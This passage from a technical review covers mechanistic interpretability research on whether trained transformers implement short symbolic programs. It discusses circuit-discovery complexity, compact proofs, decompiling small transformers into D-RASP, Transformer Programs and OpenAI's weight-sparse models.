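The usual workaround is to separate the code from the data. A program that answers questions about capitals can be three lines of code and a table of a couple of hundred rows. A program for English past tenses needs a rule for adding "-ed" and a list of irregular verbs. A person can understand either program without reading every row, and can check any row that looks doubtful. The total length is still large, but most of it is data that takes no effort to understand.

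Whether language models allow this separation is an open question. D-RASP does not force it, because the same matrix can contain both a rule and thousands of exceptions to it. The division is also probably less clean in a trained network than in the irregular-verb example, because a word might partly follow a rule and partly be an exception to it. If most of the behaviour is in the table, the short code explains very little of it.

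Stored knowledge is a strong argument against any short program for a whole language model, but a much weaker one against short programs for single behaviours, which Huang and colleagues hope to find. Copying a string that is already in the prompt, for example, requires no stored facts, so the two-line induction program can be accurate for that behaviour however many facts the rest of the network has memorized.

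### Why short programs are hard to find

A short program could exist without anyone being able to find it. Even finding a small circuit is difficult in principle. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) different sets. A cleverer search might not have to try them all, and computational complexity theory is the study of when such shortcuts exist.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard it is to find circuits in networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as the components. One of their problems takes a network, one input and a number u, and asks for a circuit of at most u neurons that by itself gives the network's output on that input. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size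 of the network unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The difficulty remains when the search is restricted to shallow networks, when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, or when the algorithm only has to be usually right. They also found that the difficulty differs between circuits that must match the network on known inputs and circuits that must match it on every input, as a program-level hypothesis must.

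Some weaker goals are feasible, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may include others that do nothing. Removing neurons in a fixed order until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back, produces such a circuit with at most one test per neuron. But this doesn't show how much of the remaining circuit is unnecessary, so the circuit's size is a poor guide to the length of the shortest explanation.

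These worst-case results rule out a method that always works quickly, but the networks people actually train may be easier. Heuristics solve many large cases of NP-hard problems in other fields, and gradient-based pruning found three-line programs for some of the small transformers in the decompilation work. Adolfi and colleagues think the worst case is still informative, and point to experiments in which existing heuristics give conflicting results or return unfaithful circuits. They analysed MLPs, which transformers contain, but did not analyse attention layers directly.

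A researcher searching for programs must choose the operations as well as the components. For ordinary programming languages, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. RASP programs always finish, so a computer could in principle try them in order of length on a finite set of inputs, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Failing to find a compact program is therefore weak evidence that none exists, because the search method may not have been good enough or its list of operations may have lacked the right one.

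### Short proofs and loose guarantees

Even if the search finds a correct program, proving that the program accounts for the network's behaviour may take a long computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

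The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In D-RASP this would take little more than one select, one aggregate and one project. But if the input is one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention and the 39s share the rest, so the explanation also has to account for small errors.

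The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some value. They measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic its computation on the weights takes.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
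| Also use the structure of the head's attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on a mathematical property of these one-layer models. If a model is right on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers, it must be right on the original sequence too. The shortest proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so it can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case among them. The proof cannot rule out failures on the inputs outside its 70.2%, but neither the model nor the explanation necessarily fails on them.

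The guarantee becomes loose because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation omits. For example, a single pattern explains almost all of the attention scores, leaving only a small remainder. That remainder comes from multiplying several weight matrices, each of which can be simplified with a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately and assumed that their errors combined in the most harmful way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. In the trained model the errors mostly do not combine this way, but nobody had a short argument for why. The researchers suspect that in many networks no such argument exists.

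Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Compact proofs are therefore a possible way to grade interpretations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later discussed them as a test that rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The length of a program is distinct from the length of a proof about it, since a three-line program can describe a network almost perfectly even when every short proof of that fact gives a weak guarantee.

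Errors have more chances to compound in a language model, which has many layers, plus the MLPs and layer normalization that these small models lacked. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which most tests of program-level hypotheses already provide.

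## Short programs recovered from small trained transformers

Decompilation turns a trained network's weights into a symbolic program. Huang and colleagues used it to recover short D-RASP programs from most of the small transformers that worked on inputs longer than their training inputs, but from only a few of those that did not. They presented the study at ICML 2026 and call it the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement simple RASP programs. Two projects from 2024 had tried decompilation on easier material.

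### Earlier decompilers

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one into a transformer with Tracr. They then trained a neural network, modeled on OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper, to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs were identical to the original code and 73% computed the same function.

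The decompiler worked on compiled weights, which are sparse and regular. Ordinary training produces dense weights without obvious structure, and Thurnherr and Riesen list this among the obstacles to practical use. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied trained recurrent networks instead of transformers. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that it updates with each new token. For each task, their system MIPS searched for the smallest such network that got every answer right, then examined its hidden states. When a network added two binary numbers, the states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS labelled the clusters with those bits, tabulated how each state led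 to the next, and looked for the shortest formulas that reproduced the table. For addition it found the schoolbook method, in which the carry becomes 1 when at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. The researchers then used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, though the proof doesn't cover the network itself.

MIPS wrote fully correct Python for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but missed 13 of those that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS failed on some tasks because the network stored a continuous quantity where MIPS expected bits or whole numbers. One such task was finding the most frequent digit in a list, which is among the easiest in D-RASP because that language allows averages.

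### How the pruning works

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, each on a single task. They tried 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads per layer, and a residual stream of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. They also tried two learning rates and two dropout settings (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training), for a total of 108 combinations per task. They kept the model that did best on long inputs, plus some others for comparison. They trained the models on inputs of at most 50 tokens and counted a model as length-generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right.

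Eleven of the tasks are algorithmic, such as sorting a list or adding binary numbers. The other 17 use formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings with an even number of a's. In the formal-language tasks, the model reads a valid string and must indicate at every position which tokens could come next.

The exact D-RASP translation of a four-layer network can have millions of lines, so the researchers never write it out. They start with a coarse graph of connections between whole heads and MLPs and remove as many connections as they can. Then they split the remaining connections into finer ones and prune again.

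Each connection has a gate, a trainable number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of keeping it. Cutting a connection replaces the signal it carried with a constant vector, which is the same for every input and every position and so carries no information about the text. The constants are trainable too. Training adjusts all the gates and constants together to make this sum small:

```
(difference between pruned and original predictions) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)
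```

The difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A gate that is only open or closed can't be adjusted gradually, so the procedure sometimes sends a random mixture of the real signal and the constant and measures how the difference changes. A larger λ produces a shorter and usually less accurate program. The researchers try many values of λ and plot accuracy against program length.

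The first round also replaces the divisor in each layer normalization with a trained constant, because the translation theorem requires linear normalization. The second round follows signals along whole paths through the network and tries to split each MLP into functions of one variable. The third removes unnecessary selects.

The researchers then try to replace the learned matrices and MLPs with entries from a small library. The entries for a select include "same token", "the position just before" and "every third position", and those for an MLP include "leave the input unchanged" and "keep only the largest entry". If no library matrix fits, they train the learned matrix further, pushing its values towards zeros and whole numbers so that a person can read it as a heat map. This training uses the loss on the original task instead of agreement with the model, so the finished program may be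 tidier than the network it came from. If no library function fits an MLP, they look at sample inputs and the resulting outputs.

In the published programs, the library accounted for 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections to the output and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest. The code is short, but a reader often needs the heat map or chart of examples printed beside a line to tell what it does.

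### Match accuracy

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program agrees with the model at every position that counted in training. For the formal languages, the two must agree at every position on whether each token in the vocabulary could come next. If errors were independent across positions, a program would need to agree with the model at about 99.9% of positions to reach 90% match accuracy on 100-token outputs.

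Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They report the shortest program that reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense.

The library replacements sometimes make a program match its model on fewer inputs. On a task that requires three majority votes over interleaved bit sequences, the pruned program for a two-layer network matched the model on 92% of inputs before the replacements and 80% after. A counting program fell from 94% to 86%. These drops are exceptions, since the average over all decompiled models was 95% both before and after.

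### Which models gave up a program

The main results use the best model for each task.

| Kind of task | Length-generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (11) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (17) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks the models failed were deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, adding binary numbers, and copying strings with repeated symbols. None of these models got more than 64% of the longest inputs right, and two got none right. The programs for three of the nine decompiled languages needed no attention. One of these languages is strings made only of 1s, where the answer is the same at every position, so the program is a constant.

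The size of the network mattered much less than whether it generalized. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations of the networks that find the most frequent character both shrank to the same three steps:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The first line has no selectors, so it averages all the tokens seen so far, which gives the frequency of each character. The second line passes those frequencies to the output, ignoring the special markers, so the most frequent character gets the highest score.

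Two networks with the same architecture can also differ in whether they yield a program. On the counting task, where the model sees "12 16" and has to write out 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, a one-layer network with four heads got 94.8% of the longest inputs right and yielded a program. The same architecture trained with a higher learning rate got none of them right and yielded no program.

The sorting program has five lines. Each position attends to numbers slightly larger than its own, with the most weight on the smallest of these. An MLP then keeps only the strongest candidate. For the input 10, 15, 4, 9, the program retrieves the smallest number, 4, at the separator. From 4 it goes to 9, then to 10 and 15. Nothing is larger than 15, so the attention there spreads out, and the MLP converts this flat pattern into the end marker.

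Networks that behave alike can run different programs. One model learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. At training step 3,300, it used two separate selects to compare the current symbol and the one before it with earlier text, then added the scores so that a position matching both stood out. After further training, an MLP combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable with a separate entry for every possible triple. Accuracy on the longest inputs was 99.8% for the earlier version and 99.7% for the later one.

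### A program for nested brackets

One of the formal languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. "aabb" belongs to the language. "abb" does not, because it closes a bracket that was never open, and neither does "aaaaabbbbb", because it goes five deep. The decompiled program has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
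new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits     = project(new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The sigmoid turns each token's score into a separate number between 0 and 1, so the program can approve several next tokens at once. The first line again averages everything seen so far, including a marker at the start of the string. The second line is the network's MLP, which applies three rules:

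- "a" can come next if #a − #b is below 4.
- "b" can come next if #a is greater than #b.
- The string can end if #a equals #b.

The table follows the program through "aaaabbbb".

| Read so far | Average of start marker, a, b | #a − #b | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | a, b |
| aa | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2 | a, b |
| aaa | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 3 | a, b |
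| aaaa | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |
| aaaab | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | 3 | a, b |
| aaaabb | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 2 | a, b |
| aaaabbb | 1/8, 4/8, 3/8 | 1 | a, b |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 0 | a, end |

An average does not preserve counts, since a share of 4/5 could mean four tokens out of five or forty out of fifty. The start marker solves this problem because it occurs once, so the MLP can compare other shares with the marker's share without using the length of the string. After "aaaa" the marker's share is 1/5 and the share of "a" is four times as large, so the depth is 4 and another "a" would be illegal. After "aaa" the share of "a" is three times as large, so the depth is 3 and another "a" is legal.

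The differences between these shares shrink as the string gets longer. After 150 brackets, one bracket changes a share by about 1/151, or less than 0.7 percentage points, so the MLP has to separate legal from illegal depths more precisely. This may be why the model's accuracy fell from 100% on strings of up to 100 tokens to 98.3% on longer ones. The test stopped at 150 tokens, so it doesn't show how accurate the network would be at 1,000.

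No library function matched the MLP in line 2. Huang and colleagues describe its threshold calculation from charts of sample inputs and outputs. The three rules are therefore a human interpretation of the MLP, and the code only calls the learned function. The rules are precise enough to test by substituting them for the MLP and measuring the match accuracy again.

The program recovered for the simplest language, brackets nested at most two deep, was not the simplest program. It has nine lines, and its attention head gives "a" and "b" unequal weights, which later lines have to correct. The program for depth 12 has 14 lines and also uses unequal weights. At depth 3 the method found no program, although the model made no errors on the test strings.

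### What a failed decompilation means

Earlier theoretical work led to the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. Huang and colleagues see their results as support for it, because they often found such programs in the networks that generalized. When decompilation fails on a network that breaks down on long inputs, they think the network probably relies on heuristics that no short program describes. They acknowledge that the method could also miss a short program, for instance because layer normalization cannot be made linear, but consider this uncommon. If researchers can explain every failure in one of these two ways, no result could count against the conjecture.

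The success criterion is easier to meet for models that generalize. Any correct sorting program will agree with a model that sorts correctly at every length, but if a model gives wrong answers on long inputs, the program has to reproduce each of them. Some of the link between generalization and decompilation could therefore be due to the criterion.

Huang and colleagues examined six models that each got at least 99.4% of inputs right at training lengths. On the longest inputs, five models got none right and one got 50.8%. The researchers reran the first round of pruning, this time requiring agreement only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three models then passed, but the other three still had a match accuracy near zero once layer normalization was made linear.

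The result supports the paper's claim for three of the six models, which could not be simplified even where they were almost always right. The other three originally failed because they behaved erratically on long inputs, and short programs could probably describe them within the range they had learned. Huang and colleagues point out that programs for short inputs would not explain why the models fail on long ones, where layer normalization matters more.

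The five languages where a length-generalizing model resisted decompilation are harder to explain. All five models scored 100% in every length range, which is better than the models for bracket depths 4 and 12, and those did yield programs. The five languages are:

- strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row
- brackets nested at most three deep
- repetitions of "aaaa"
- repetitions of "abab"
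- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0

A short program for the depth-3 brackets exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-4 rules produces one. Either the trained network does not use those rules, or it uses them in a form the method cannot express.

The second explanation is plausible because all five models failed at the same step, which replaces the divisor in layer normalization with a constant. Three of the five, including the one for depth-3 brackets, have a single layer with a single head. Huang and colleagues' published line-counting code gives only 14 lines for the complete translation of such a network if the MLP is kept whole, so these three did not fail because their programs were too long. Adding layer normalization to D-RASP as an element-wise operation would let it express them exactly in about as many lines, but the variables would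 be in the network's own coordinates, which people cannot read directly.

Some evidence also supports the paper's explanation. In a test that pruned connections but kept the original layer normalization, most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. But a network with one layer and one head has only 13 connections at this level, so even a dense graph of it is small.

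According to theory, C-RASP cannot express flip-flop, the last language in the list. The conjecture therefore gives no reason to expect length generalization, yet the model scored 100%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy. A hard test would include strings with a long run of 2s after the last 0 or 1, and such runs are rare in random strings. They also note that the failed decompilation is consistent with the theory. Both points may be correct, but they did not build the harder test set needed to check the first.

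For each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which networks had generalized to longer inputs, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Different seeds produced exceptions in both directions.

| Task | Length-generalized | Decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
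| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Generalizing was strongly associated with yielding a program, but at least three networks generalized without yielding one, and at least three yielded one without generalizing. The claim that models which do not generalize cannot be decompiled therefore holds only for the models in the main results.

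The study's results are consistent with the conjecture that length-generalizing transformers usually run short programs. In the main results, the method recovered programs from 17 of the 22 length-generalizing models and from none of the other six. One of those six scored 88.3% on the longest inputs, just below the cutoff, and counting it as length-generalizing would change the first figure to 17 of 23. The five exceptions count against the stronger claim that every length-generalizing transformer runs a short program, unless someone shows that the method missed their programs. A decompiler that can handle ordinary layer normalization would settle this. If it found a short program in the depth-3 network, that would show the current method had missed it, and if it found none, the network would be a counterexample.

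### What the experiments leave untested

Choosing the best of 108 configurations shows whether a transformer can learn a short program, but reveals little about how often one does. In the counting task, only one seed in ten produced a network that generalized. Nobody can train a frontier language model a hundred times and keep the most readable one. Partly trained networks were also hard to decompile. After 1,400 steps, the model that copied unique symbols was right on 99.9% of inputs at training lengths and 81% of the longest ones, but its layer normalization still could not be made linear, and the method worked only on the final version.

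The largest vocabulary had about 150 tokens, so the biggest token-by-token matrix has about 22,500 entries and fits in one picture. The variable for triples of symbols has 4,096 possible values with 16 symbols, but with GPT-2's vocabulary it would have more than 100 trillion, too many for a heat map.

Single-task training also makes the pruning easier. In a network trained only to sort, any component that does not help it sort can be replaced with a constant. In a language model, the same heads and MLPs contribute to many behaviours. To decompile one behaviour, a researcher would have to choose texts that represent it and train the gates on them. The constants that replace everything else might then be wrong for other texts where the behaviour occurs. Huang and colleagues leave this to future work.

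## Models trained so that a program can be read off

Decompilation starts from an ordinarily trained network, and it fails when the network's internals don't fit the symbolic language. Other researchers change the network before training so that whatever it learns will be easier to read. This lowers accuracy, requires more computation, or both.

How much researchers can read off a model depends on what they change about it. They can convert a Transformer Program, a design from 2023, into Python code that gives the same output as the network on every input the network accepts. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, are language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Researchers can trace small circuits in them, but a person still has to work out which program, if any, a circuit runs.

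### A transformer that converts to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman and colleagues train models called Transformer Programs, in which every variable has its own slot in the residual stream, as in a model compiled with Tracr. In an ordinary transformer, the components' results overlap there. The stream begins with two variables, the token and its position, and every attention head and MLP adds another. Most variables can take only k values, with k between 8 and 64 in the experiments.

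Each head learns which variable to use as its query, which as its key and which as its value. It also learns a table that assigns one key value to each query value. At each position, the head attends to the nearest position with the matching key value and copies the value from there. If nothing matches, it attends to the first token. An MLP takes two variables and looks up its output in another table, which has 64 rows when each variable has k = 8 possible values. Heads that only copy values can't count, so some heads output the number of matches instead.

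Each of these choices is all-or-nothing, so training relies on random mixtures, as it did for the gates in decompilation. The network has a score for every option and mixes the options according to their scores. A temperature controls how even the mixture is. Without the randomness, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at the starting temperature of 3, and the top option has practically all the weight at the final temperature of 0.01. After training, the researchers keep only the top option for each choice, and a script writes the result as Python.

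The first test used strings such as "a1b2b2a", where the model should output the number that followed the last letter earlier in the string, here 1. A model with two layers and one attention head per layer got every test string right. As in the copying program, the first head stores the previous token at each position, and the second head finds a number whose stored letter matches the current one.

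The learned code is less general than the handwritten version, though. A person would write `indices - 1`, but the learned code lists each position separately: position 5 attends to position 4, position 6 to position 5, and so on. The list covers only the ten positions in the training strings, so the program doesn't specify what to do with longer inputs.

### Accuracy on small and larger tasks

Friedman and colleagues then trained Transformer Programs on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to introduce RASP. Strings had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The line counts below are for the code after automatic clean-up and include basic library functions.

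| Task | Correct tokens | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Count how many tokens share each frequency | 98.4% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 |

The sorting program that Huang and colleagues decompiled has five lines, but the two counts aren't comparable, because the Python code writes out tables that D-RASP stores in a matrix. The programs also differ in content. In one of the learned sorting programs, a head attends to a 1 if the current position is near the start and to a 4 if it is later. If the head finds a 1, the program is more likely to output 1 in the first positions. This is a sensible guess for eight-token strings, and the program combines many such guesses. A reader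 can follow each guess in a debugger but won't find anything that resembles a sorting algorithm.

Doubling the string length and vocabulary from 8 to 16 made standard transformers worse and Transformer Programs much worse. In the hardest setting, the gap between them was more than 50 percentage points. The counting tasks were exceptions, probably because Transformer Programs have built-in counting heads.

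This gap could mean that the restricted design can't express good solutions, or that training doesn't find them. In at least one case, training was the problem. Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for reversal with 16 tokens, but three training runs from a random start reached about 24% accuracy. When they set the attention heads and the MLP's inputs to the handwritten solution and trained only the rest, the runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When they also left the second head's matching table to training, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%. Leaving that head's choice of variables to training gave 14% to 20%.

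### Transformer Programs on text

A variable with 32 values cannot give every word in a natural language its own value, so the model learns several codes for each word. For named-entity recognition (marking the people, places and organisations in a sentence), the best model used four codes per word, each with 32 possible values. The other tasks were to classify whole sentences. The baseline for named-entity recognition gives each word its most common tag, and the baseline for the other tasks classifies a sentence by its words, ignoring their order.

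| Task | Baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The Transformer Programs did about as well as the standard transformers, but those were also small and were trained only on the task's own data, with pretrained word vectors. On film reviews and subjectivity, the baseline did as well as both kinds of model, so these two tasks barely test whether a program can use context. The entity and question tasks give better evidence that it can. None of the models predicts the next word of a text, as a language model does, which is a much harder task.

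One rule in the entity program makes "location" more likely if the previous word has a certain code. The words with that code include "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match", so a reader can see exactly what the rule does and still be unable to say what the code means. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the larger programs as collections of separate features instead of single algorithms.

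### Better training and shorter formulas

Adaptive Transformer Programs (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, ICLR 2025) changed the training method. According to *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), training with the original random mixture (Gumbel-Softmax) tends to get stuck in poor solutions and does not force clean choices. The adaptive version starts with that mixture and gradually replaces it with one based on Sparsemax, a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax at a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while Sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. The network can therefore try different options early in training and settle on one later. The variables still take values from a fixed set.

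Zhang and colleagues kept this training schedule in their Discrete Transformer but made each variable a single number, which can be a fraction. Each head copies one number from one earlier position, and each small MLP turns two numbers into one. The researchers then fit a program to the trained network. For each head, they check whether it always attends a fixed distance back, or always to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they use a program called PySR to search for a short formula that reproduces its outputs.

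One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code is a tangle of coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to

```
y = x_now + x_before − 2 · x_now · x_before
```

which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The conversion is no longer exact by design, as it was for Transformer Programs, so the researchers have to measure how well the formula fits.

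The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer solved 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks perfectly, while MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues built for recurrent networks, solved 21. Two of the Discrete Transformer's misses came close, with 98% on balanced parentheses and 99% on binary addition, but it scored only 2% on a physics task about magnetic fields. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule PySR's standard operators could not express, such as recognising palindromes. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with fractional values, including a moving average and a falling object, with an average error below 0.01. MIPS does not apply to these tasks.

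The programs were usually a few dozen lines long. Larger networks produced longer ones, because several heads learned to do the same thing. The program from a four-layer network trained to add the last two numbers was 78 lines long, and a mild penalty on the output weights during training cut this to 22.

Zhang and colleagues say that they traded expressive power for readability. All their sequences had ten tokens, and tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Restricting each MLP to two input numbers also limits what a small network can do. A small two-layer network failed on the parity of the last three bits until its MLPs could take three inputs.

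They also showed that a network's design affects which algorithm it learns. To output the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally used an MLP to compute their difference. When the researchers removed the MLPs, it used a head that attends to the larger number and copies it. In a task about a spring, when they blocked access to the two most recent outputs, the network learned a different but mathematically equivalent formula. The program from a constrained network is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary one, which has other parts and may have learned another method.

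### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a looser approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style models to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept shrank during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The models also have one dense table of which token tends to follow which, because its meaning is obvious and the sparse weights then don't have to store that information.

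To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, while everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value over the training data. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the network severely damaged performance on the task.

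The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quote and record which kind it is, and a later head copies the kind to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues give this as a diagram and a description, but it is easy to write in loose RASP:

```
is_quote = tokens in { (" , (' }
kind     = +1 for (" , −1 for ('
answer   = aggregate(select(is_quote, true, ==), kind)
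```

A positive result means a double quote and a negative result means a single quote. Writing the circuit as a program makes its limits easier to see. If an earlier string in the file used the other kind of quote, the two values average to zero and the program gives no answer. On such files, the model must either fail or use something the circuit leaves out. Gao and colleagues claim the mechanism only for their task's examples, and they found that some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. A small circuit for one set of prompts is a good starting point for a program-level hypothesis, but the hypothesis still needs testing beyond those prompts.

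They did test such predictions for a circuit that decides whether a list should end in `]` or `]]`. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Unlike the decompiled bracket program, this circuit has no start marker to correct for length, so a long list should dilute the signal. The signal was diluted as predicted, and the full model wrongly closed long nested lists with `]`. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made it wrongly close a flat list with `]]`.

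Dense models of similar ability made the dilution mistake too. This is some evidence that they also judge depth by an average, but other mechanisms could fail on long lists as well.

The researchers studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly understood. Even in the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task first.

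### The price of sparsity

Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, called this a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has.

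Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and they rule out training a readable frontier model this way. They hope instead to use a series of sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger systems.

In a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper does not yet answer this, and it notes that capable models may do complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

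### How much of a sparse model people can explain

The tasks cover only a small part of what even these models do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights across all the text a model might see. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those tokens with up to 100 short Python functions, each of which returns true or false for every token. One weight in OpenAI's model, for example, matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

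A function passes if turning the weight back on only where the function is true undoes at least 75% of the damage from turning it off, and turning it back on only where the function is false undoes at most 25%. The function must also be false on at least half of the positions. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights with a function that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
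|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Judged by the first column alone, 12% of the weights in an ordinary model would appear explained. With 100 attempts per weight, some functions fit the original text by luck, and nearly all of these failed the strictest test. The sparse models kept their advantage on that test, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description.

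These functions are also much weaker than a program for the model. They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most check a single token, and none tracks anything across a text, such as whether a string is still open. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their functions can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may miss some weights that have a clear role.

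Another follow-up, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), replicated OpenAI's main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". OpenAI's pruning method rewards a circuit for being small and getting the task right, whereas Huang and colleagues' first rounds of pruning rewarded agreement with the original network. A circuit can therefore do the task in a way that the whole model does not. Removing the circuit's nodes shows that the model needs them, but they could play a different role in the full model than in the isolated circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

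### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with four layers. Before every attention and MLP block they added a "bridge", a pair of maps that translate activations between the two models. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded matching the dense model's next-token predictions when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the rest.

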